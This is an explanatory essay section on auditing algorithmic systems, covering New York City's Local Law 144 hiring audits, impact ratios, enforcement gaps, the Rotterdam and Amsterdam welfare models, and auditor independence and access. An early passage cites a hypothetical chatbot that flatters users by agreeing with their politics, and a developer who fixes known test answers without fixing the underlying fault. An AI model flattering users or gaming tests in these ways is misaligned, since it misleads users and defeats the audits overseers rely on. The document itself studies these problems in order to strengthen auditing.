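| Records | Whether the training data underrated women, and whether the company knew | Differences between the documents and what the software actually does |
| The model itself | How the software combines the gap with other facts | Which of the rejected applicants could do the job |

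Casper and colleagues argue that testing a system's outputs can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. They give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access would have to compare many conversations and could never be sure she had tried enough. If she could examine the model's internal state and show that it contained no information about whether a user was liberal or conservative, she would have much stronger evidence that the chatbot couldn't tailor its answers in this way.

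*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) is more positive about black-box access. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because outputs can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

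For most systems that decide on benefits, debts or jobs, records seem to matter more than the model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues were concerned mainly with advanced AI models, which are very hard to interpret even with full access, and they acknowledge that the methods for interpreting them are still immature. A simple scoring model is much easier to read, but an auditor who had every number in the warehouse model would still not know whether Ana could do the job, and so could not calculate an error rate. The auditor would need records of who applied, their sex, and some independent evidence of their ability.

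### New York's compulsory hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the world's first law requiring published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions must have their tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use such tools.

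DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that treats the output as one factor among several can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply.

The audit doesn't have to establish who could do the job. It compares how often each sex and racial group advances:

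impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. The warehouse software would get a perfect 1.0, because it advances half of each group. For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group above the median. That can also mislead, because a tool could place equal shares of women and men above the median but hardly any women in the top 5%, and an employer might interview only that 5%.

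Researchers found few audits. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that only 18 of 391 employers had complied after six months. Some of the other 373 may have been exempt because they didn't use a covered tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, where an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is exempt. Some employers may also have stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had put some off, although the city had not yet taken action against anyone.

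*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough search for audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, but the team published its data and code. The city keeps no public collection, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which would have erased the earlier results if the researchers hadn't saved copies.

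In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Many of the other results were hard to interpret. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. It also allows invented test data when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they could not show how the tool treated real people.

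Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference those applicants could make. If x people are missing from the figures, a group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose that, in the example of 100 men and 100 women, 20 more people applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.0. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the figure would be 28%. The true share is unknown,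 but either figure is a good reason not to treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a pass.

### Who checks the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

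The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale reports that in September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and that in October it proposed a rule to stop companies blaming their technology for breaches of consumer law. In late November 2026, Local Law 144 still required the same audit, publication and notices. More staff should help DCWP find employers that ignore the law, but even perfect enforcement would only produce more audits of the kind that Gerchick and colleagues criticised.

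### The Rotterdam and Amsterdam models

Journalists learned more about Rotterdam's welfare model than any claimant could have. From 2017, the city used a statistical model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 social assistance recipients were most likely to be breaking the rules. People with high scores could face an investigation, but officials decided what to do about their benefits.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, requested the model under freedom of information law and investigated it with the magazine WIRED. Rotterdam eventually released the code and the model, and its files turned out to contain the training data too, so the journalists could calculate scores themselves. They invented typical claimants and changed one characteristic at a time, as the warehouse auditor did with Ana's career gap. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score.

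A higher score is not necessarily an error. To prove an error, the journalists would have needed to know how often people with each score broke the rules. They had good access to the model and its records, but the training data covered only people the city had already investigated, so they did not know whether anyone else had broken the rules. Their evidence shows unequal treatment more clearly than unequal error rates.

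Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after its own audit office warned of possible bias. The journalists explained the problem when they published their results in 2023.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model by leaving out obvious characteristics such as nationality, testing for bias before using the model, and adjusting it after finding that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. In a live trial in 2023, the adjusted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported this in 2025, with the city's cooperation. An auditor who had tested the adjusted model only on old data might have approved it.

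### Who pays the auditor?

Under New York's law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the tool's supplier, but still has a reason to keep clients happy. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that reported whether tools had "passed" various standards. They found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool, even though some of its audits lacked data on the sex or race of most applicants. Employers might not publish bad results, so this doesn't prove favouritism.

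An auditor can produce a good result without falsifying anything. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is exactly 0.8, and any one analysis is equally likely to come out above or below that by chance. The auditor could use last year's applicants, this year's, or both, and could add or remove other employers' data. If she tries five versions and they vary independently, the chance that at least one comes out above 0.8 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Versions that share data would vary less, but publishing only the best one would still mislead readers. An employer can do the same by approaching several auditors.

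Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless, but American law requires the auditors of listed companies to register with a public board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could license auditors of algorithms and prevent employers from shopping around for one. They also recommend that an employer register its audit with the enforcing agency before using the tool. A stronger rule would let that agency assign the auditor and fix the fee, as a public body can for medical reviewers.

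Independent auditors also need access that the company can't easily restrict. Gerchick and colleagues note that auditors working under New York's law had trouble getting data they considered necessary, and that published audits seldom state what access the auditor had. Companies object that outsiders might leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose several ways to prevent this:

- an online connection that lets the auditor run any test on the model without copying it
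- a mock version on which she can develop tests before the company runs them on the real one
- a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors work inside nuclear plants
- confidentiality agreements with legal penalties

Confidentiality agreements should protect the model and people's data but leave the auditor free to publish her findings. Otherwise she could have to turn down the work, like the statisticians who offered to help Ofqual but would not sign its confidentiality agreement.

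People who test a system without the company's permission need a different kind of protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to look for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms of service in this way would not be a crime under the main US computer misuse law. A site could still close their accounts or sue them, so a safer rule would also protect public-interest research from those responses.

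### Must anyone act on the findings?

An employer in New York City can publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the tool. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that the city's guidance confirms the audit law doesn't require employers to act on the results. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) still preserves candidates' right to sue for discrimination and the powers of the city's human rights commission. In December 2025, New York State also wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it and that no less discriminatory alternative would do.

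Publishing a bad ratio could therefore help candidates win in court. That gives employers a reason to fix their tools, but also to decide that the audit law doesn't cover them. Requiring every employer to register its screening tools, covered or not, would make the second choice harder.

A ratio below 0.8 should not trigger an automatic ban on the tool, because a single applicant can change the result for a small group. If three out of ten applicants from a small group advance, compared with 40% of the largest group, the ratio is 0.75, and one more success would raise it to 1.0. It would make more sense to require the employer to investigate a low ratio, publish an explanation by a set date, and stop using the tool if it can't justify the difference.

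### How audits and appeals can help each other

Auditors can use complaints to decide where to look. If several women appeal after the warehouse software rejects them over career gaps, the auditor can test gaps first rather than trying hundreds of characteristics. But the complaints have to reach someone who compares them, which most of the test calls in New York did not. The DoorDash settlement is more promising because workers will be able to send details of their trips straight to DCWP, where the research division can look for patterns. Workers won't have to prove, or even suspect, that others have the same problem.

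Audits can help people decide whether to appeal and help reviewers choose which cases to read. Of the 500 women whom the warehouse software rejected, 200 could do the job, so a rejected woman has a 40% chance of having been wrongly rejected, compared with 20% for a rejected man. The 40% figure doesn't prove that the software was wrong about Ana, but it is a good reason to look at her application again.

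Reviewers can find more errors if the audit also identifies the cause. Suppose the software rejected 150 of the 500 women because of career gaps, and 120 of those could do the job. Reading 150 files at random from the 500 would find about 60 errors, while reading the 150 with gaps would find 120. Barach reports an even larger gain from ranking decisions by how much a person's protected characteristics changed the score. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group. But he used public data on incomes and reoffending, not a working hiring system, and he counted people as harmed if his own test changed their result. The figures don't show how many of those people were qualified.

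An audit could also lead to corrections without any appeals. If the law required the company to reopen every rejection the faulty rule had caused, the company would have to review Ana's case again even if she had never suspected an error.
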